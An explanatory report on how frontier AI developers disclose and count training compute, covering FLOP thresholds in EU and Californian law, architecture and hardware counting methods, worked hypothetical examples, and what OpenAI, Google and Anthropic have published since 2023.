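# Disclosure of Training Compute by Frontier AI Developers

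## What training compute is and what it means to disclose it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have used this number in rules for the most advanced models. Some developers publish it, but most of the leading ones don't, so outsiders can only estimate it.

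Disclosing compute can mean several things, from publishing a figure in a technical report to telling a regulator privately that a model has exceeded a compute threshold. People who call a developer transparent or secretive about compute often have different kinds of disclosure in mind.

### The basic vocabulary

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Our World in Data (2025) defines a FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually store numbers with a decimal point). The total number of FLOP in a training run is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week at that speed,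 one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

These operations adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the training data, the computer uses the parameters to make a prediction, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The total arithmetic therefore grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, describes compute as typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples.

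The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower, selected dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Post-training used to add little to the total compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case, but post-training's share may no longer be so small. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the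 time of use, so a pre-training figure alone probably explains less about a new model than about an older one.

Developers often record compute in GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip used for most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. GPU-hours don't account for the chip's speed. Much of what outsiders know about compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, it points out that 20 GPU-days today amount to more FLOP than 20 GPU-days did ten years ago. Chips also run below their rated speed in practice, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A training run's utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that it achieves, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for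 large runs. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires both the chip's peak speed and the utilisation.

### Why regulators and researchers took an interest

Compute attracts interest mainly because it has tended to rise with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts unseen data. Better prediction has usually brought better performance on practical tasks. Developers have responded by using more compute. The training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

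A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the planned model size and amount of data. Capability would be a better measure, but it cannot be tested until the model exists. Heim and Koessler emphasize that compute can be estimated early because this lets a regulator know about a powerful model before anyone can use it. They add that a company renting out the chips could confirm how much computing a customer had used without learning how the model works.

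The most advanced models also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI finds that spending on the largest training runs has been growing 2.4-fold a year. A rule that applies only above a high compute threshold therefore affects a few rich companies but not universities or small firms. Nobody in this debate claims that compute measures danger directly. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and people disagree about how imperfect it is.

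### Three amounts that recur in law

Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The three that matter most are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A single A100 GPU running continuously at its full rated speed would need about ten years to perform 10^23 operations, about a thousand years for 10^25 and about ten thousand for 10^26.

The European Union treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute reaches 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission chose this threshold because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed image generator with one billion parameters, whose 200,000 GPU-hours of training on A100 chips put it almost exactly at the threshold. Epoch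 AI gives Stable Diffusion 3, another image generator, as an example of a model with reported compute below 10^23 FLOP.

European law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Inflection-2, a language model from the American company Inflection AI, is at the threshold with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a little above it at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI considers GPT-4 the first model of this scale and had identified more than 30 others at or above the threshold by June 2025. Training a model of this scale costs tens of millions of dollars.

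The American threshold is 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports to the federal government above that figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Californian law now uses the same number to define a "frontier developer". Epoch AI, in a list that runs to mid-2025, estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be closer to the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative and allows for anything between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders could not say with confidence whether the model exceeded the threshold.

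### Four things that "disclosure" can mean

Of the models just named near the two higher thresholds, only Inflection-2 has a training compute number that Epoch AI took directly from the developer's announcement. This is a **published figure**, meaning one that the developer has stated publicly.

More often developers release **published ingredients**, public facts from which an outsider can calculate the compute. Either the parameter and token counts or the GPU-hours and chip type are enough. Even a regulator may have to work this way. For one language model that it did not name, the European Commission took the figure of 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips from the model card (the developer's published description of the model), assumed a utilisation of 50%, and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The utilisation was a guess, and at 30% the result would have been about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

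A document can contain numbers about training compute and still leave the total unclear. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documents behind 41 releases of models whose weights (the bulk of their parameters) anyone can download. They used criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for compute used in final training. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or compute budgets, but said too little about the method or about which stage of training the numbers covered. They chose their sample and left out models that developers keep closed, so the result doesn't represent the industry as a whole.

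A **confidential report** gives the figure only to a public authority. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

**Threshold status** is thinner still. It is the bare fact that a model is above or below a given threshold, without the figure.

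### One model, disclosed four ways

Heron is an invented language model with 200 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. It was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By a common approximation, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Heron. Suppose Heron's developer makes only one kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | The public learns | A regulator learns | A business customer learns |
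|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure: "2.4 × 10^25 FLOP" on the model card | The total, but not which activities it includes | The same | The same |
| Published ingredients: 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | Enough to calculate about 2.4 × 10^25 | The same | The same, plus a model size that helps in judging running costs |
| Confidential report of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | The total, and how the developer reached it if the rules require that | Nothing about compute |
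| Public threshold status: "above 10^25" | A minimum and no maximum | That the duties tied to the threshold may apply | The same minimum, and a hint that the supplier has extra legal duties |

Disclosing the ingredients is in one respect better than publishing only the total, even though the total looks like the most generous of these disclosures, because a reader with parameters and tokens can redo the calculation instead of taking the result on trust. How much the ingredients help depends on which ones the developer chooses. If Heron's card had given 17 million GPU-hours on H100 chips and no utilisation, a reader assuming the usual range of 30–50% would get anything from 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is too wide for a careful comparison with a rival model, but all of it lies above the European threshold, so it would still show that Heron is over the threshold.

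If Heron's report is confidential, its customer would still get some documentation, because European law entitles companies that build on a model to it. The European Commission's FAQ lists the model's architecture and parameters and the type and origin of its training data, but not compute or the amount of data. The customer could therefore know the number of parameters but be unable to calculate compute without the amount of data. The public would have to rely on outside estimates. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Heron, an error of that size would mean an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 or 5.3 × 10^25.

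Stating only whether a model crossed a compute threshold reveals the least about its scale. Heron and Grok-3 are both above 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used nineteen times as much compute. Threshold status is also easy to confuse with the legal category of systemic risk. The European Commission can place a model in that category even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP, and can exclude a model above that line if the developer persuades it that the model poses no such risk. A developer who announces only that Heron is in the category therefore hasn't disclosed whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

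A developer can combine these forms of disclosure and use different ones for different audiences. For example, it might publish Heron's parameters, report the full compute figure to the AI Office, and tell no one how it counted the compute.

### Consistent, complete and verifiable

Disclosed figures are **consistent** if developers count compute the same way, so that a larger figure reflects more computing, not just a broader definition. Heim and Koessler found no standard method in 2024 and recommended counting pre-training alone. The European Commission uses two definitions in a single document. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts the compute that directly updates the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a cumulative total that also includes compute used for purposes such as generating non-public synthetic data (artificial training examples). If Heron's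 developer had used a further 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to generate such data, it could honestly report either 2.4 × 10^25 or 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the definition.

A record is **complete** if it covers the models and the compute that matter. Missing models are easier to notice than missing compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and listed another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but could not rule out. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and research, and the European Commission lets them leave out exploratory work that improved the model only through what people learned from it. A figure can therefore comply with the rule and still omit a large part of the compute the developer used.

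A figure is **verifiable** if someone other than the developer can test it. A regulator may be able to demand records that a journalist or a customer will never see, so the same figure may be verifiable for some people and not for others. If Heron's developer published the total together with the parameters and tokens, anyone could check the multiplication, but all three numbers would come from the same company, and the check wouldn't reveal a false token count. A stronger test needs a source outside the developer, such as the usage records of the company that rented out the chips. Even then, the tester has to allow for some imprecision. The European Commission accepts estimates that developers judge accurate to within 30%, so a report of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Heron would be compatible with a true value from about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25.

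## How training compute is counted, and why two correct figures can differ

Developers and outside researchers can calculate training compute by working out how many operations the training needed, based on the size of the model and the amount of data, or how many the chips performed, based on the length of the run. The two methods usually give somewhat different figures for the same model. Larger differences come from the choice of which activities to count, and European and Californian lawmakers and independent researchers have reached different conclusions about what to include.

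### Counting operations from model size and data

The architecture method starts with a single token. In the forward pass, the computer runs the token through the model to produce a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this costs about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model's layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. At every layer it does one calculation for the layer's parameters and another for the inputs that the layer received. Epoch AI puts the cost of each calculation at roughly that of the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, which makes six in all:

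C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, with each token counted every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and C is about 1.5 × 10^23. Generating text requires no backward pass, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token.

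This form of the formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, P must be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, because the idle experts do no arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database, counts parameters this way, as does *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that compares the compute of several small models. OpenAI made a similar adjustment for T5, one of the models compared in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. T5 uses only half its parameters for any one token, so OpenAI counted three operations per parameter instead of six.

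The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same text. The compute used for attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. OpenAI ignored it in the GPT-3 paper because it was typically less than 10% of the total. That estimate is still about right for some large models. In a benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives.

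Attention takes a larger share of compute in smaller models. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, lists it at 9.46 × 10^23, and attention over texts of 8,192 tokens would account for most of the difference. The same paper lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B at 1.29 × 10^25, but the formula gives 3.5 × 10^24 for its 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A calculation that assumed very long texts throughout training could produce a gap that large. The higher figure exceeds the European Union's 10^25 threshold, while the lower one is about a third of it.

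### Counting operations from chips and time

The hardware method doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If a developer used several kinds of chip, H is a weighted average of their speeds. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer can calculate each period separately and add the results. A total in GPU-hours already combines N and L. For ImageGPT, an image generator from 2020, OpenAI stated only that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplied this by a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

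Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the calculation, but the peak speed can also be uncertain. A chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so its peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so confusing these two formats puts the estimate off by a factor of two. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers didn't state the format, Epoch AI estimates that this uncertainty could change the result fourfold.

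The software that developers use to measure operations can introduce a further difference of a factor of two. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some tools count as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their peak speeds, and so does Epoch AI. When it has enough information for either method, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture, since this avoids guessing utilisation.

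### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its training compute both ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the dense, 405-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The architecture formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the reported figure after rounding.

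According to Meta's model card, training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. On 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used at once, this would take about 78 days. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the architecture figure implies a utilisation of about 35%. But the paper gives higher rates of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when Meta trained on very long texts.

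| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Architecture formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture formula plus attention, as NVIDIA counts it | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at Meta's stated utilisation of 38–43% | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 50%, using the 8-bit peak speed by mistake | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Lost time and the operations used for attention can explain most of the gap between 35% and the stated rates. Meta's rates describe chips that are busy training, whereas the GPU-hours probably also include periods when the run had stopped. In one 54-day stretch, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. Meta still kept the run going for more than 90% of that stretch, so stoppages would lower an average of 41% to about 37% at worst. If Meta counted attention when measuring utilisation,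 as NVIDIA does, the run needed 4.1 × 10^25 operations and the implied rate rises from 35% to about 38%. Together these corrections are enough to close the gap, although some of the GPU-hours may instead have gone to fine-tuning.

A third explanation applies to many other models but probably not to this one. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers often delete them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from six operations per parameter to eight. Meta did not recalculate activations in the main stage of pre-training, which used texts of about 8,000 tokens.

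The two methods can also disagree by far more than they do for Llama 3.1 405B. The European Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed language model with only 1 billion parameters, using GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the architecture formula, using that much compute would have required 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number in any of the Commission's other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50%, or the hours included other work, such as running a larger model to help teach this one. *UberWeb* uses the architecture formula and gives only 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same number of parameters. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

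### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), this includes any compute that a developer uses before deployment to make the model more capable, whether by pre-training it, fine-tuning it or generating synthetic data for it. The European Commission concluded that it couldn't write a complete list because methods change too quickly. In its July 2025 guidelines, it instead tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what does and doesn't count.

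| Activity | Counted? | The Commission's detail or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Yes | Always part of the total |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes | Includes samples that the developer discards |
| Training older weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | The new model contains the results of that training |
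| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | May be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is an earlier form of the same model |
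| Training reward models and value functions | No | These are auxiliary models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

The compute used to generate discarded data counts only in some cases. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to select the 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the output, none of the compute counts. The guidelines don't mention abandoned pre-training runs, but the same reasoning would exclude a run if none of its weights end up in the model.

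The exemption for public data may give developers an incentive to publish synthetic data. A developer that generates a large synthetic dataset and keeps it private has to count the compute used to generate it. On a literal reading, publishing the dataset removes that requirement, even though the model benefits equally.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format, even though an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one and an H100 can do twice as many per second. Switching to 8-bit training therefore doesn't change the result of the architecture formula. With the hardware formula, a developer who switches has to use the chip's higher 8-bit peak speed.

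Developers may choose either method, or another one. The Commission allows a margin of 30% of the reported number, partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training ends. It expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin can matter near a threshold, since a developer could in good faith estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really used 10^25. For Llama 3.1 405B, every result based on Meta's stated utilisation is within 30% of the company's own figure, but the result based on 50% utilisation isn't. When a developer has to notify the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, the Commission asks for the compute to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the margin guarantees.

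The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### California's clause and two competing proposals

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

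The counting clause doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, evaluations, failed runs or a margin of error. Under the clause, the total "shall include" the activities it lists, which sets a minimum and leaves open what else counts. Two developers with identical models could therefore reach different totals and both reasonably claim to have followed the law. The legislators seem to have expected revisions, since they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition. The department must consider whether developers can easily apply the definition and whether outsiders can verify the result.

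Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a much broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including work that contributed nothing directly to the final model. This covers versions that were trained but rejected in favor of a better one, teacher models, most evaluations, and mathematically unnecessary multiplications by zero that the chips carry out. They argue that when a lower count brings lighter duties, developers have a reason to move work into exempt activities, and that having few exemptions limits how much they can move.

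Casper and colleagues propose two main exemptions. Developers needn't count the compute behind open models and datasets they get free from others, partly because the amount may be unknown. They can also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rule doesn't discourage it. Developers would have to justify such exemptions in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit the first exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the earlier work. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

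The same paper proposes a separate threshold for cost. Machine-generated text takes a lot of computing but little money, while human-written text takes a lot of money and no computing, so a developer can lower either measure by raising the other. The paper acknowledges that its proposal leaves some ambiguity. A company may use the same basic research in several models, and it isn't obvious which project that research belongs to. The Commission avoids this problem by leaving out exploratory research.

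The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in May 2024. Casper and colleagues report that the Forum would count only the end-to-end training of the model, leave out recomputation and discarded branches of development, and let the calculation vary with the context. They object that this would let companies omit substantial parts of their work. The Commission's later rules fall between the two positions. Like the Forum, the Commission excludes recomputation and most discarded work, but it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including all rejected samples.

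### A model at the 10^26 threshold

Osprey is a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 5 × 10^11 (500 billion) active parameters. Its developer pre-trains it on 27 trillion tokens, of which 10 trillion are private synthetic data generated by an earlier model with the same number of active parameters. The developer then improves Osprey by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 5 trillion tokens of answers and the developer updates its parameters according to how good the answers are.

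| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating the answers for reinforcement learning | 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 10.1 × 10^25 |
| Generating the private synthetic data | 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 11.1 × 10^25 |

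If the developer counts only pre-training, Osprey used 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. Counting everything that updates the parameters raises the total to 9.6 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. Adding the computation that produced the answers takes Osprey over it. The European Commission's cumulative count also includes the computation that generated the synthetic data, which brings the total to 11.1 × 10^25. Osprey exceeds the European threshold under all of these counts, because even the lowest total is eight times that threshold.

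Whether Osprey is a frontier model in California depends on what "computing for" reinforcement learning means. The developer could argue that the phrase covers only the updates, since they are what trains the model. The more natural reading also includes generating the answers, because reinforcement learning can't happen without them, and this would make Osprey a frontier model. Whether the synthetic data counts is less clear, since another model produced it before the training run began. Casper and colleagues would include it, along with the reward models, the rejected versions and the failed runs, so their total would exceed 11.1 × 10^25 by an unknown amount.

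When a model is this close to the threshold, small technical choices matter as much as the legal ones. The developer who stops counting at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP has used the simple formula, which leaves out attention. Adding 5% for attention would bring that total to just over 10^26. An outsider could make a much larger mistake by using Osprey's total parameter count in place of its active parameters. If the total is 2 trillion, pre-training alone would appear to have taken 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

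### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). The student can become much more capable than it would with the same amount of training but no teacher. The compute figure for the student depends on whether it includes the compute used to run the teacher, or even to train it.

*Scaling with Collapse* gives three figures for the training compute of Google's Gemma 3 12B, each correct for what it includes. Training the student model alone took 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the teacher's forward passes brings the total to 2.46 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.80 × 10^24, more than four times the first figure. The last increase is almost exactly the compute the paper lists for Gemma 3 27B, so the calculation apparently treats that model as the teacher.

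The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model, but not the compute used to run it. If the teacher model in distillation writes private text for the student to learn from, its forward passes clearly count as synthetic data generation. In another form of distillation, the teacher reads existing text and the student is trained to match its predictions. The guidelines don't name this case, but their general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities suggests that those passes count too. If so, the European figure for Gemma 3 12B would be the middle one.

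That reading could bring small models into the European category of systemic risk. Suppose Osprey's developer trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The updates take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. But if Osprey generates those tokens, its forward passes take another 10^25, which brings the cumulative total to 1.3 × 10^25. Adding Osprey's own training raises the total to 12.4 × 10^25, which also exceeds the Californian threshold.

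Casper and colleagues would add the teacher model's training compute to the student's. They point to DeepSeek-V3, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of training the model from which it distilled. But a developer that distilled ten students from one teacher would then report the teacher's training ten times, and each student would appear to be at least as large an undertaking as the teacher. If the teacher is left out, a student's reported compute can make it look much weaker than it is, because the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability.

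### New versions of older models

Developers often build a new version by training an existing model further. Suppose that a year after releasing Osprey, its developer spends another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning and releases the result under a new name. The developer could truthfully report 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of additional training. Under the Commission's rules, the figure is 13.6 × 10^25, because the compute used to produce Osprey's original weights also counts. The Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the result has a new name. California's clause likewise covers the original run and later modifications. If the developer had kept Osprey's first version below 10^26 by counting only the updates, the same method would now give 12.1 × 10^25, which is above 10^26.

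The rules differ when another company does the further training. In California, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't appear to become one. In Europe, the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Osprey, that threshold would be 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

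The second company needs the original figure to apply this test. If Osprey's developer hasn't disclosed it and the company can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company would then become a provider after less than a tenth of the training otherwise required.

Under the Commission's rules, the compute a developer must count also depends on how it reuses a model. If Osprey's developer starts a successor from Osprey's weights, it must add all of Osprey's 11.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the successor's total. If it trains the successor from scratch on text generated by Osprey, it adds only the compute used to generate the text, which is 10^25 FLOP for 10 trillion tokens.

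## What developers have published about their own models since 2023

Before 2023, leading developers usually published enough information for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on skills that appear only in larger models, lists parameters, tokens and training FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, so the architecture formula gives 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the listed figure. PaLM used the most compute of these models, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

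OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute for its leading models in March 2023, and Google soon published much less about its own. Meta and several Chinese developers continued to publish parameter and token counts. Other companies have released isolated figures, such as a dollar cost or a chip count, often in interviews.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it withheld them because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Without these details, readers cannot calculate the training compute either from the model's size and training data or from the hardware used.

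OpenAI didn't say which reason applied to which detail. Competition is a plausible reason to withhold the compute figure, because a rival who knew it could estimate the cost of matching GPT-4. The safety reason is harder to apply to this figure. Someone trying to copy the model would learn how much hardware to buy but not how to train it, and OpenAI didn't argue that this would be dangerous. Details of the architecture and training method would help an imitator far more.

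OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name the third parties or set a date. This would have been a kind of confidential disclosure to advisers OpenAI chose rather than to a public authority.

Compute still plays a central part in the report. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict how well a large model would perform before training it. It trained small models by the same methods, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their results:

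L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, this time from models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

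OpenAI published charts with the compute axis scaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can see that one model used a thousandth as much compute as another, but not how much either used. Knowing the absolute compute for any one model would be enough to convert the whole axis. For example, if the model at one thousandth had used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, GPT-4 would have used 2 × 10^25.

In the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, GPT-4 scored zero for disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's entry, *OpenAI: GPT-4*, justifies the score by quoting OpenAI's refusal in the GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI could have earned the point with a number rounded to one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its training hardware and duration, and marks the estimate as low-precision.

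### What the closed developers put in their documents

Google took a similar course with Gemini but did not announce it as OpenAI had. Outsiders had known how many parameters PaLM had and how many tokens it was trained on. In *Gemini*, its paper on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it had trained the largest version, Gemini Ultra, on "a large fleet" of TPUv4s, AI chips of its own design, in several data centres. It called this a significant increase in scale over its previous flagship, PaLM 2. Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini* quotes another passage of the paper, which says that training the smaller Gemini Pro took a matter of weeks and "a fraction of the Ultra's resources".

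None of these details is enough to calculate total training compute. The chip type fixes the peak speed in the hardware formula, but "a large fleet" could mean any large number of chips. A comparison with PaLM 2 is useful only if PaLM 2's compute is known, and a fraction of Ultra's compute could be any smaller amount. Epoch AI used test scores and what it knew about Google's hardware to estimate Ultra's compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, again with low precision.

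Later Google cards contain even less on hardware. The hardware entries in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* name TPUs and explain, in identical words, why TPUs are good for training large models. They omit the chip's generation, so a reader can't look up its peak speed. The Gemini 2.5 models are also mixtures of experts, so an outsider using the architecture formula would need the number of active parameters. Epoch AI doesn't attempt an estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but places it above 10^25 FLOP because of its performance and the computing resources available to Google DeepMind. Detail is scarce even though Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than two dozen cards for the Gemini family alone, up to Gemini 4 Argon.

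Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training data. Generating the synthetic data could add to the European compute count, but an outsider would have to know how much Anthropic generated and with what model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights with different safeguards, so one compute figure would cover both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, likewise describes two configurations of a single model, so counting product names would overstate the number of training runs.

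For the Claude models released up to mid-2025, the public evidence on compute is indirect. Epoch AI based its estimates for the five it lists above 10^25 FLOP on test scores, comments about cost and comparisons with other models. It estimated Claude Opus 4's compute from the likely scale of smaller Claude models, and had no figure from Anthropic to check the estimate against.

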